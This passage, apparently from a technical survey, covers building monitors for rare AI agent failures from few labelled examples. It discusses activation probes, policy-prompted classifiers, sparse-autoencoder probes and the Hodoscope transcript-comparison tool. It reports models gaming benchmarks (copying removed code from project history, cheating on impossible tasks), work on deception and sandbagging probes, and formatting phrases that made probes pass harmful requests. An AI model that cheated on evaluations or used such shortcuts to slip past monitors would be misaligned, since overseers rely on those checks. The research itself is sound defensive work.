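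These engineers want an explanation of the alarm, which is different from wanting a monitor they can read in full. Kotowski and colleagues see little practical use in a monitor that can't name the affected channels, and worry that it would make people trust such systems less. Engineers would rather miss a few affected channels than search through many irrelevant ones. They also distrust alarms that come too early, because an alarm that nobody can confirm at the time looks false.

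The uninterpretable monitors were not always worse at identifying the affected subsystems. Telemanom could identify them, although nobody can follow its calculations. The isolation forest could not, because it gave only one overall score. The five-deviation rule did best on Mission 2's full set of channels, where 96 per cent of the subsystems it flagged were affected and it flagged 92 per cent of all affected subsystems.

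Reducing false alarms can make the explanations worse. On six channels of Mission 1, pruning raised Telemanom's PPV from 15 to 99.9 per cent, but its recall for affected channels fell from 74 to 28 per cent. An engineer would therefore get much less help identifying which channels a real anomaly had affected.

*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings from reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, and flags readings that it reconstructs badly. A short summary of the network's activations, in which each entry has an assigned meaning, then indicates the type of anomaly and where it started. In early results, detection varied between wheels and between types of anomaly, a weakness that an average score over all wheels would hide.

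## Experiments with language-model monitors trained on few examples

Unlike satellite operators, the developer with three confirmed break-ins has a language model already trained on a great deal of text about hacking, servers and deceit. The developer can train a small probe on that model's activations, or describe a break-in in words and prompt the model to detect one. Researchers have tried both methods with very few labels.

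### Training a probe

To train the simplest kind of probe, an engineer runs the language model over each labelled text and records the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the model's calculation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and produces 8,192 activations per token at each of them. The engineer then averages these over the tokens of the text, a step called mean pooling, and the probe turns the average, ā, into a probability that the text is a positive:

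p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·ā + b))

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and a text of three tokens gave (2, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 2). The average is (2, 1). With weights w = (0.8, −0.3) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and p is 0.69.

Training means finding the w and b that minimise

Σ cᵢ × (−ln qᵢ) + ½ × (sum of squared weights)

Here qᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of text i, and cᵢ is the weight of that text. Tyagi and Heimersheim set the weights so that the two classes have equal total weight. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive then counts as much as about 583 negatives. Without this correction, a probe could do well by labelling every text harmless.

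As with the pump, negatives alone are enough to set a threshold. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, for example, sets the threshold so that its probes flag at most 1 per cent of neutral chat conversations, then measures how much deception the probes catch.

With so few examples, a probe's good score on its training data is almost no evidence that it will work on new texts. A probe with 8,192 weights can fit any assignment of labels to 8,193 texts, even a random one, unless the activations happen to line up in an unusual way. The penalty on large weights determines which of the many perfectly fitting probes is chosen. Whether that probe also works on new texts depends on the language model's earlier training.

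Choosing which layer to probe also takes labels. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies probes for social bias, reports that testing every layer can raise the AUC by up to 0.06 and that the best layer differs between models. Someone with only three positives can't tell whether a layer is better or scored higher by chance. In the same experiments, with the small samples typical of an audit, two more flexible, nonlinear kinds of probe had median AUCs 0.068 and 0.015 below the linear probe's. Restricting the probe therefore helped, even though people can't read linear or nonlinear probes.

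### One to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples in two tasks. The first was to recognise spam among the emails of the energy company Enron, with 1,750 negatives and activations from Google's Gemma-2-9b. The second was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives. These answers came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then pressured to give a different answer.

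They compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table gives the average advantage of using all the negatives, for the five probe types with the highest AUC. The text messages are a second spam collection, on which they tested the email probes without retraining them.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
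|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives help most when positives are few, as a simplified probe shows. Suppose the probe's direction runs from the average negative to the average positive, and single texts vary around their class average with variance v. With three texts of each class, the variance of the estimated direction is v/3 + v/3, or 0.67v. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, it is v/3 + v/1,750, or 0.33v. Starting from 100 texts of each class, extra negatives also roughly halve the variance, but the drop from 0.02v to 0.01v hardly matters.

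The benefit did not carry over to text messages, where recall fell. This may be because 1,750 ordinary Enron emails give a precise picture of that kind of email, which is of limited use for a different kind of message. The developer's transcripts will also change whenever customers give the agents new kinds of work.

Other conditions made these tasks easier than the developer's. To test whether probes can find a concept the language model already has, the experimenters kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked, and only questions that it answered correctly without pressure. The same filtering would have excluded a break-in by a method that the model doesn't recognise as a break-in. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model.

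Above all, the researchers could measure their success only because spam isn't rare. They trained on three spam emails as if there were no others, then identified the five best types of probe by testing on a large collection of emails, half of which were spam. A developer who really has only three positive examples could train all the same probes but couldn't tell which five were best.

They also trained probes on models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples, with some exceptions. This fits the idea that the useful prior information is in the language model, since the probe is equally simple in every case.

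### Artificial positives

When real positives are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for new ones that differed in structure. Doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised the AUC of the five best types of probe by 0.026 and their recall by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling the number of positives worked best.

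Using GPT-4o-mini to multiply the positive examples by 10 or 20 lowered performance, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. The experimenters suspect that the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style, and they found that some of the artificial emails were very similar to one another. Performance fell most for a probe that only compares a text with the average positive and the average negative. When one real email is expanded to twenty, GPT-4o-mini has written 19 of the 20 emails in the positive average. However, probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features kept improving.

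McKenzie and colleagues went further and trained their probes for high-stakes conversations on about 8,000 examples, all of them artificial. They had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, invent pairs of situations. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is poisoning the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in making compost. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, varying the language, length and tone. The researchers removed ambiguous cases and tried to remove messages with telltale words. Even so, a classifier that only counted words labelled 88.9 per cent of the training data correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "crucial" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low stakes.

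The probes had learned more than these words, since a word-counting classifier did far worse than the best probe on six sets of conversations and documents from other sources. But on messages about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors, and the researchers could not explain why. Some of the probes' mistakes on handwritten test cases are easier to understand. A request for help with "responsible money laundering" could pass as harmless, as could a request for instructions on harassing people that followed a question about a holiday in Barcelona.

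Adding as few as 32 labelled examples, half of them positive, from the conversations the probe would monitor improved its performance significantly. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor. The artificial examples remained useful even with 256 real ones. But the researchers did not fine-tune the language-model monitors on the same real examples, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of monitor gains more from them.

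The mean-pooled probe did best when training data was scarcest. Two probes with more elaborate designs, which give some tokens more weight than others, overtook it once they had enough examples. The probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned language model with one billion parameters, and fewer than one with eight billion. This is again what we would expect if more restricted monitors need fewer labels, but the probes also used activations from a model with 70 billion parameters, which is much stronger than either fine-tuned model.

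None of these monitors could work alone on rare failures. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55 per cent. If one conversation in 10,000 were high stakes, reviewers would find one real case in about 230 of the probe's flags, or in about 180 of the language model's. GPT-4o labelled which test conversations were high stakes.

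### A written policy in place of labels

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that take a written policy and a text as input and classify whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for several uses, including cases where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. Developers can change such a monitor by editing the policy, without labelling any examples.

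OpenAI tested the two gpt-oss-safeguard models on its own moderation data by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right about every policy. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was right on 46.3 per cent of texts and the smaller one on 43.6 per cent. GPT-5, a much bigger general-purpose model, scored 43.2 per cent in its reasoning mode, and the open model on which the larger monitor is based scored 32.5 per cent. So training in how to apply policies helped, even though the monitor had no labelled examples for the policy at hand.

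OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than this and may be the better choice for complex risks. The report includes no scores for those classifiers, so the size of the gap is unknown. Someone with only three positives could not train such a classifier anyway. OpenAI was still building on the same two models in March 2026, when it published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) with a set of ready-made policies to use as prompts.

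*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such monitors follow written policies, using 1,000 artificial conversations and three policies for each. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next ones had about 29, some of which made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions. The hardest expressed rules of this kind in invented terms that could not have appeared in a model's training data. The table shows how often a monitor named exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

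| Monitor | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, given the whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, given the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a severe test, since a conversation broke about six rules on average and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A developer who only wants to know whether an agent broke into a server needs much less from a monitor. But the rise from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent is useful to policy writers, because it came from giving the monitor one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted. With a short list of separate questions, a person can also check the answer to each one.

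Wording can mislead prompted monitors too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes counted a statement as a violation when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or denied it.

*LPG* (2026) tested whether monitors use their policies by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting just that rule from the policy and asking for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36 per cent. It apparently relied mostly on a general idea of unsafe conversation, so a person who reads its policy learns little about how it behaves. This check requires no new labels, and the developer could run it on three break-ins.

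Prompted monitors also need some labels. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four versions of their instruction and chose one for each language model by testing all four on labelled conversations. The wording made a large difference, particularly for small models, and three positives would have been too few to show which version to choose. Asking the models to reason before answering substantially improved only one of the six compared, and the smallest Llama model gave an invalid answer 77 per cent of the time when asked to do this.

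A policy can also be used to generate synthetic training data. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), from the company Plurai, starts with a task description and a few unlabelled examples. A language model lists the ways cases can differ and writes borderline cases of each kind. Another model then defends the proposed label before a panel of model judges, and the method keeps the case only if all the judges agree.

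The researchers fine-tuned small models on the surviving cases. On four tasks, such as checking that a chatbot never reveals where an employee is, fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 52–80 per cent to 87–96 per cent. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 75–89 per cent on the same human-checked cases. But GPT-5-mini, given only a prompt, came within two percentage points of the fine-tuned model on three of the four tasks. Testing on artificial cases also overstated the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On the privacy task, it scored 98 per cent on artificial cases and 87 per cent on human-curated ones. A developer who tests a monitor on invented break-ins should expect a similar gap.

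### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

A probe for deception would be valuable because deception may not be visible in the text. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained one on role-playing scenarios with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.706 for reports by a simulated trader who had used an insider tip, and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on the new datasets reached at least 0.86, so the activations contained the information, but the direction the first probe learned from the role-playing examples generalized poorly.

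They then broke the role-playing activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and trained probes on only some of them. When they used labels from the new datasets to search for the best selection, 8 to 15 components were enough to raise the AUC to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars also tried a more obvious selection. They took the components that best separated honest from sandbagged answers and trained a probe on role-playing examples using only those components. The probe did worse than chance on sandbagging, tending to score honest answers higher than sandbagged ones. Such a monitor is worse than none, because reviewers who start with its highest scores will read the wrong cases first. Reversing the scores would fix this, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled sandbagging examples.

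Readable descriptions helped somewhat. A language model compared the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference and judged whether it would apply to other kinds of deception. A probe on the 19 components with the best ratings reached 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging, without any labels from either dataset. That closed 78 and 25 per cent, respectively, of the gap to the selections made with labels. This is direct evidence that descriptions of a monitor's inputs can replace some missing labels, but it comes from one model and one training set, and nobody has checked whether the descriptions of the components are accurate.

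### What the probes respond to

In many tests, the text reveals the behaviour. The instructions may tell the model to sandbag, or the model may mention its plan in its written reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias on text without such passages. Removing the passages lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The experimenters also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On those models, the AUC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

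An AUC of 0.51 is close to chance. When the evidence is in the text, a prompted monitor can use it too, and the probe's advantage is that it uses little compute. These results are discouraging for the hope that probes would catch the silent cases.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even steeper fall. The AUC of its probes for malicious requests dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the experimenters removed the most predictive words. Chance is 0.5, so the probes now almost always ranked a malicious request below a harmless one. Similarly, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test mostly respond to the layout typical of benchmarks.

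In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject detected lies about other subjects with an AUC of 1.0. But all the examples followed the same template, so *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned the template.

However, probes use both the wording of a request and something beyond it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict three properties of the capability that a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe got all three right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a word-counting classifier. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60 per cent and the classifier to 39 per cent.

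*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probes for harmful requests. The probes clearly outperformed word counting on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. However, probes trained on a language model kept a similar AUC on two later versions of that model, so a developer need not collect new positive examples for every update.

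### Why few examples invite shortcuts

Some shortcuts arise by coincidence. Suppose texts have 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in half of them at random. With three positives and three negatives, a given feature has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in every positive and no negative, so about 16 features will separate the classes perfectly by chance. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, almost certainly none will. This is another reason why Tyagi and Heimersheim saw such a benefit from extra negatives when positives were few.

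Extra negative examples can't remove a shortcut that comes from the positive examples. Suppose 70 per cent of all break-ins start with the same software tool, which ordinary transcripts never mention. The chance that three randomly chosen break-ins all involve the tool is 34 per cent. For ten it is 3 per cent, and for 32 it is about 1 in 90,000. A probe trained only on break-ins that use the tool may detect just the tool and miss the other 30 per cent of break-ins.

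A test on one of the three known break-ins would not reveal such a shortcut, just as it would not reveal reliance on the server's name in the earlier example. Training on artificial variations of the three cases may strengthen the shortcut, because a language model asked for similar transcripts is likely to mention the tool again.

A developer can still look for shortcuts without finding more positives. They can delete suspicious words from the known cases and see how far the scores fall. They can also write a harmless counterpart to each known case in nearly the same words, such as an authorised security test with the same commands, and check that the probe scores it lower. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on such pairs, which made probes more robust in a small pilot study. Both checks depend on someone suspecting the right feature, and a probe's weights are little help in identifying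 it.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends a check that an engineer can run without having a suspicion to test. The engineer runs cross-validation twice, first splitting the texts at random and then keeping all texts from the same template together, so that the probe is always tested on templates that were not in its training data. If the second score is much lower, the probe has been relying on the templates. The developer could group transcripts by incident in the same way, but only after break-ins from at least two incidents have been discovered.

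## Experiments on readable features and searching without labels

An engineer who suspects that a probe relies on a shortcut learns little from its weights, because they apply to thousands of unnamed activations. An SAE probe, which takes the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as inputs, is easier to check because people can describe many of those features in words. Suppose the developer's three break-ins all activate features for password files, deleted logs and one software tool. An expert who reads the descriptions can remove the tool feature as a likely shortcut and keep the other two.

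SAE probes might also need fewer labels. If a few features are enough to identify a break-in, a probe has to learn only a few weights, whereas an ordinary probe on Llama-3.3-70B has to learn 8,192.

### How an SAE probe works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations x of one token into a much longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z. Engineers train both on a large body of unlabelled text to minimise

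(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The entries of z are never negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero. A language model describes a feature by comparing texts in which the feature is highly active with texts in which it is not, and naming the difference.

None of this requires labelled failures, but it adds no information about the text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the rewritten activations contain less information than the originals, because the decoder can't reconstruct the originals perfectly. An SAE probe can therefore outperform an ordinary probe only if the benefit of having the information in a new form outweighs the loss.

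Choosing the features also takes labels, and some irrelevant features will be active in all three break-ins by chance. An expert may be able to rule these out from their descriptions.

### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran Google's Gemma-2-9B over each text and took the activations at the last token. For the SAE probes, they gave each feature the score

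|average among positives − average among negatives|

and fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features with the highest scores. The SAEs had between 16,000 and a million features to choose from.

If someone tries many SAE probes and reports the best test result, that probe may have just been lucky. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated how an engineer would choose a method. The engineer trains five ordinary methods on the raw activations (logistic regression with and without a prior reduction to principal components, nearest neighbours, boosting and a small neural network), picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and uses it on the test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. If regression has a validation AUC of 0.91 and an SAE probe has 0.93, the engineer switches to the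 SAE probe, and the test AUC shows whether the switch helped.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the engineer switched probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This was expected, because built-in assumptions matter little when labels are plentiful. The harder conditions were meant to favour SAE probes.

| Difficulty | What the experimenters varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
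|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | Positives from 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

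In the last two conditions, validation data would have misled the engineer, so the experimenters compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated everything except the distribution shifts and got similar results.

This is the broadest evidence against the idea that readable features save labels, though the results from its smallest samples are less informative than they look. With two or three examples, there were too few to hold any out for validation, so the experimenters picked each method's settings on the training data. With slightly more, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the experimenters broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At those sizes, the toolkit was close to an SAE probe alone. It still did no better than the ordinary methods, which counts against SAE probes but doesn't show whether an engineer could tell when to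 use one.

The study also did not test a problem like the developer's, with three positives and thousands of negatives. Positives always made up at least 5 per cent of the examples, or about 51 in a set of 1,024.

Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about SAEs from such results. In an online exchange, one participant argued that a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have produced better probes. The researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not make probes transfer much better to new data, so the lack of such an improvement is weak evidence that SAEs miss the concepts.

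Current SAEs do miss concepts, even under ideal conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations out of 16,384 known features, each of them a straight direction, so that they could check an SAE's answers. They measured detection by F1, which combines PPV and recall:

F1 = 2 × PPV × recall / (PPV + recall)

The features of the best SAE reached about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with plenty of labels reached 0.974. The SAEs had 4,096 features, fewer than the artificial data contained, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than a language model has concepts. Better SAEs may narrow this gap, but Marks's objection stands until somebody builds a near-perfect SAE for a real language model.

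### Striking out the wrong features

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether reading the features would help to repair a probe. They took three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly and kept the eight highest-scoring features for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance to the task. The researchers then compared a probe on all eight features with a probe on only the feature that o1 ranked highest.

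On the first task, detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations, pruning raised the AUC on the French sentences by 0.024. On the second, judging whether a sentence answers a question, it raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.052. On the third, recognising politicians among historical figures, it lowered the AUC by 0.077, so the average change across the three tasks was close to zero. The main text describes the third change as an increase, but the appendix lists the task as a failure of pruning, and the stated conclusion is that the task needs all eight features.

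Four of the eight living-room features show what went wrong:

| Description of the feature | Relevance rank | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Objects used in scientific experiments | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The computing feature was a shortcut, and o1 was right to rank it low. But any expert would keep the living-room feature, and it responded only to the English phrase, not the French one. The feature about laboratory objects, which any expert would delete, did as well on French as the best of the others. With 300 test sentences, the difference between 0.65 and 0.64 is too small to be meaningful, but 0.65 is clearly better than guessing. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find out why the laboratory feature worked,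 but they suspect either a poor description of it or some quirk of the test sentences.

Automatic descriptions of features are sometimes poor. On a task about places in Italy, one feature had an AUC of 0.989 on its own but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An expert who trusted that description would have discarded the best feature available.

Three tasks are too few to settle whether pruning works. Descriptions did help Yoo and Skapars choose components for a deception probe, with a large gain on insider trading and a small one on sandbagging. Both studies used a language model to do the reading, so neither measures how well a human expert would do.

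Removing a feature from a probe can be right even when it lowers the test score. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2024) describes preliminary work on probes for requests related to biological weapons. The researchers trained the probes on artificial requests and noticed that one SAE feature counted strongly towards "harmless". It was active on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as a request for 2,000 words, which happened to be more common in the harmless training examples. When they removed the feature and retrained the probe, its performance fell on most of the artificial test sets but stayed the same on requests written by people. The artificial test sets had the same pattern as the training data, so a probe that used the feature scored better on them.

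The experimenters then showed that the shortcut was dangerous. They added each of three formatting instructions to 300 harmful requests, and both the SAE probe and an ordinary probe on the raw activations passed almost all of the 900 prompts as harmless. When they looked for weaknesses using the ordinary probe's largest weights instead, they came up with phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely fooled either probe. Inspecting the SAE probe therefore exposed a serious fault in both probes, one that had improved most of the test scores.

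### Experiments in which SAE probes did better

In Anthropic's experiments, SAE probes were slightly better detectors than ordinary probes on artificial requests and slightly worse on requests written by people. Their biggest lead was on requests that the experimenters had translated into other languages or encoded, where SAE probes had an AUC of 0.96 and ordinary probes 0.90.

These results depended on max pooling, which means taking each feature's highest value over all the tokens of a text. If a long transcript mentions a password file once, max pooling preserves that mention, while the activations at the last token may hardly reflect it. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes on the last token beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2 per cent of tasks, but with max pooling they did so on 19.6 per cent. That share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary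 probes could also use the whole text, having learned how much weight to give each token. Over half of the pooled probes' wins had therefore come from comparing a monitor that used the whole text with one that used only its end.

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports results more favourable to SAE probes. Tillman and Mossing, working at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features. They trained the SAE on 136 billion tokens of text and then on chat conversations. Max-pooled SAE probes detected harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions better than ordinary last-token probes did. They did worse on the sentiment of film reviews when labels were few, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise. Max pooling made the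 ordinary probes worse, but Tillman and Mossing did not give them a learned weighting of tokens, so part of the SAE probes' lead may again come from the pooling.

With few labels, their best method on most tasks was to add a question to the end of each text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and train an ordinary probe, without an SAE, on the activations at the very end. The question prompts the language model to concentrate information about violence in those activations. This requires an extra run of the model for every text, but it adds prior information through a sentence anyone can write. As in most earlier studies, positives and negatives were equally common in training, so the result may not hold with three positives among thousands of negatives.

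SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary ones in two of Tillman and Mossing's four tests of distribution shift, where they trained on English texts and tested on other languages. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite with translated requests, but they had trained their SAE on extra biology texts, which may have given it better features for that subject.

The clearest case for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, built a monitor that finds names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire could not train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on artificial messages and tested on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probe had higher recall on the real messages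 than ordinary probes, including some that learned how to weight tokens. It also lost less recall between artificial and real messages.

Goodfire offers several explanations for why its results differed from earlier work. The gap between artificial and real messages may have been wider than the shifts in other studies. Much of the text was Japanese, which the underlying Llama model handles less well, and the SAE probes had no advantage on English alone. The monitor also classified each token separately, so it did not use pooling. The SAE was small, with eight features per activation, while most earlier studies used about 32. A larger SAE tends to split one concept into several narrow features, which could explain why a living-room feature does not activate on French text.

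Two details limit what we can conclude from this result about readable monitors. A fine-tuned language model, smaller than the one Goodfire probed, found as many items exactly and more in part. The best SAE probe also passed its features to a random forest, so an engineer could read the inputs but not the trees' combined vote.

Restricting a probe to a few inputs can reduce the number of labels it needs, even without an SAE. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compares two probes that predict whether a request calls for a tool. One used 94,720 activations and had an AUC of 0.9998 on its 900 training prompts but 0.880 on new prompts. The other was trained on the same prompts but used 151 neurons, and its AUC on new prompts was 0.934. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the second probe has fewer inputs but is not much easier to read. These results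 come from one benchmark, and the paper warns against concluding that ordinary probes are weak everywhere.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in combinations absent from their training data. An agent that breaks into a server by combining ordinary steps in an unusual way would pose this problem.

### Searching with no known failures

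All of these probes need at least a few labelled failures. A developer who has none could look for anomalies, as satellite operators do, but agents do many unusual things that are harmless. *Hodoscope* describes a tool of the same name that compares groups of transcripts. If one model often does something that other models on the same tasks hardly ever do, a person should look at it. The developer can record which model produced each transcript automatically, without anyone having to read the transcripts and label failures.

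The tool first splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out file and project names, so "read a range of lines from a source file" describes the same action in any project. Another model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a standard algorithm places the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

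For each group g and each point p on the map, the tool then calculates

Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

If one model's actions have a density of 0.08 at some point and those of three others have 0.01, 0.02 and 0, the difference is 0.08 − 0.01, or 0.07. The map shows such places in red. A reviewer clicks on a few points there, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favours actions in red areas that are far from those already on the list, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar actions.

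The researchers found a new problem in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code removed from a project. One of the red areas for MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of commands that read the project's history. The benchmark's makers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark was repaired, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and it took almost four times as long to run. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks and that MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of them and the other four models two each. A loss of two tasks could partly be luck, but the longer running time supports the explanation that MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying.

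The other two tests involved rediscovering known misconduct. On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating, the researchers compared GPT-5's behaviour on impossible tasks with its behaviour on the original, solvable ones. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, they compared iQuest, a model that had been able to look up future fixes, with four other models. The table gives the average position, in the reading order, of the first action that was clearly misconduct.

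| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were misconduct | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

The tool reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. On Commit0, that reduction was only five actions, because the misconduct was so common that a random search would have found it almost at once. ImpossibleBench is the better test, and most of the gain there came from the comparison between groups. The positions also refer to the reading list for the group with the misconduct, and a reviewer wouldn't know in advance which group that was. But reading the first four actions for each of the 15 models on Commit0 would still take only 60 actions.

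### From a discovery to a monitor

A prompted monitor can read every action, but it may miss an exploit that nobody has described to it, so such a search may still be useful. The Hodoscope researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's commands for reading the project history and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known exploit, the model recognised the problem immediately. This was a single case, and a stronger model might have seen the problem unaided, but the weakness is plausible because the command is innocent in most projects and is cheating only if the history contains the answer.

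The researchers also tested whether their discoveries improve a monitor that already has a good instruction. They added six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map to the prompt. The AUC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684, and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.679 to 0.712. But the AUC of the strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning, fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its recall at a false positive rate of 5 per cent fell from 86 to 58 per cent. The examples may have led it to look for those six patterns and neglect others, even though the researchers stated in the prompt that the list was incomplete. A developer who adds three known break-ins to the prompt of a strong monitor could also make it worse, and would have too few other break-ins to detect the decline.

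Hodoscope depends on a comparison group that behaves differently. If every model on Commit0 had copied from the history equally often, the density differences would have been close to zero. Very rare behaviour is also a problem, because a single incident doesn't form a cluster. The developer's three break-ins, for example, would be three points among the actions of ten million transcripts.

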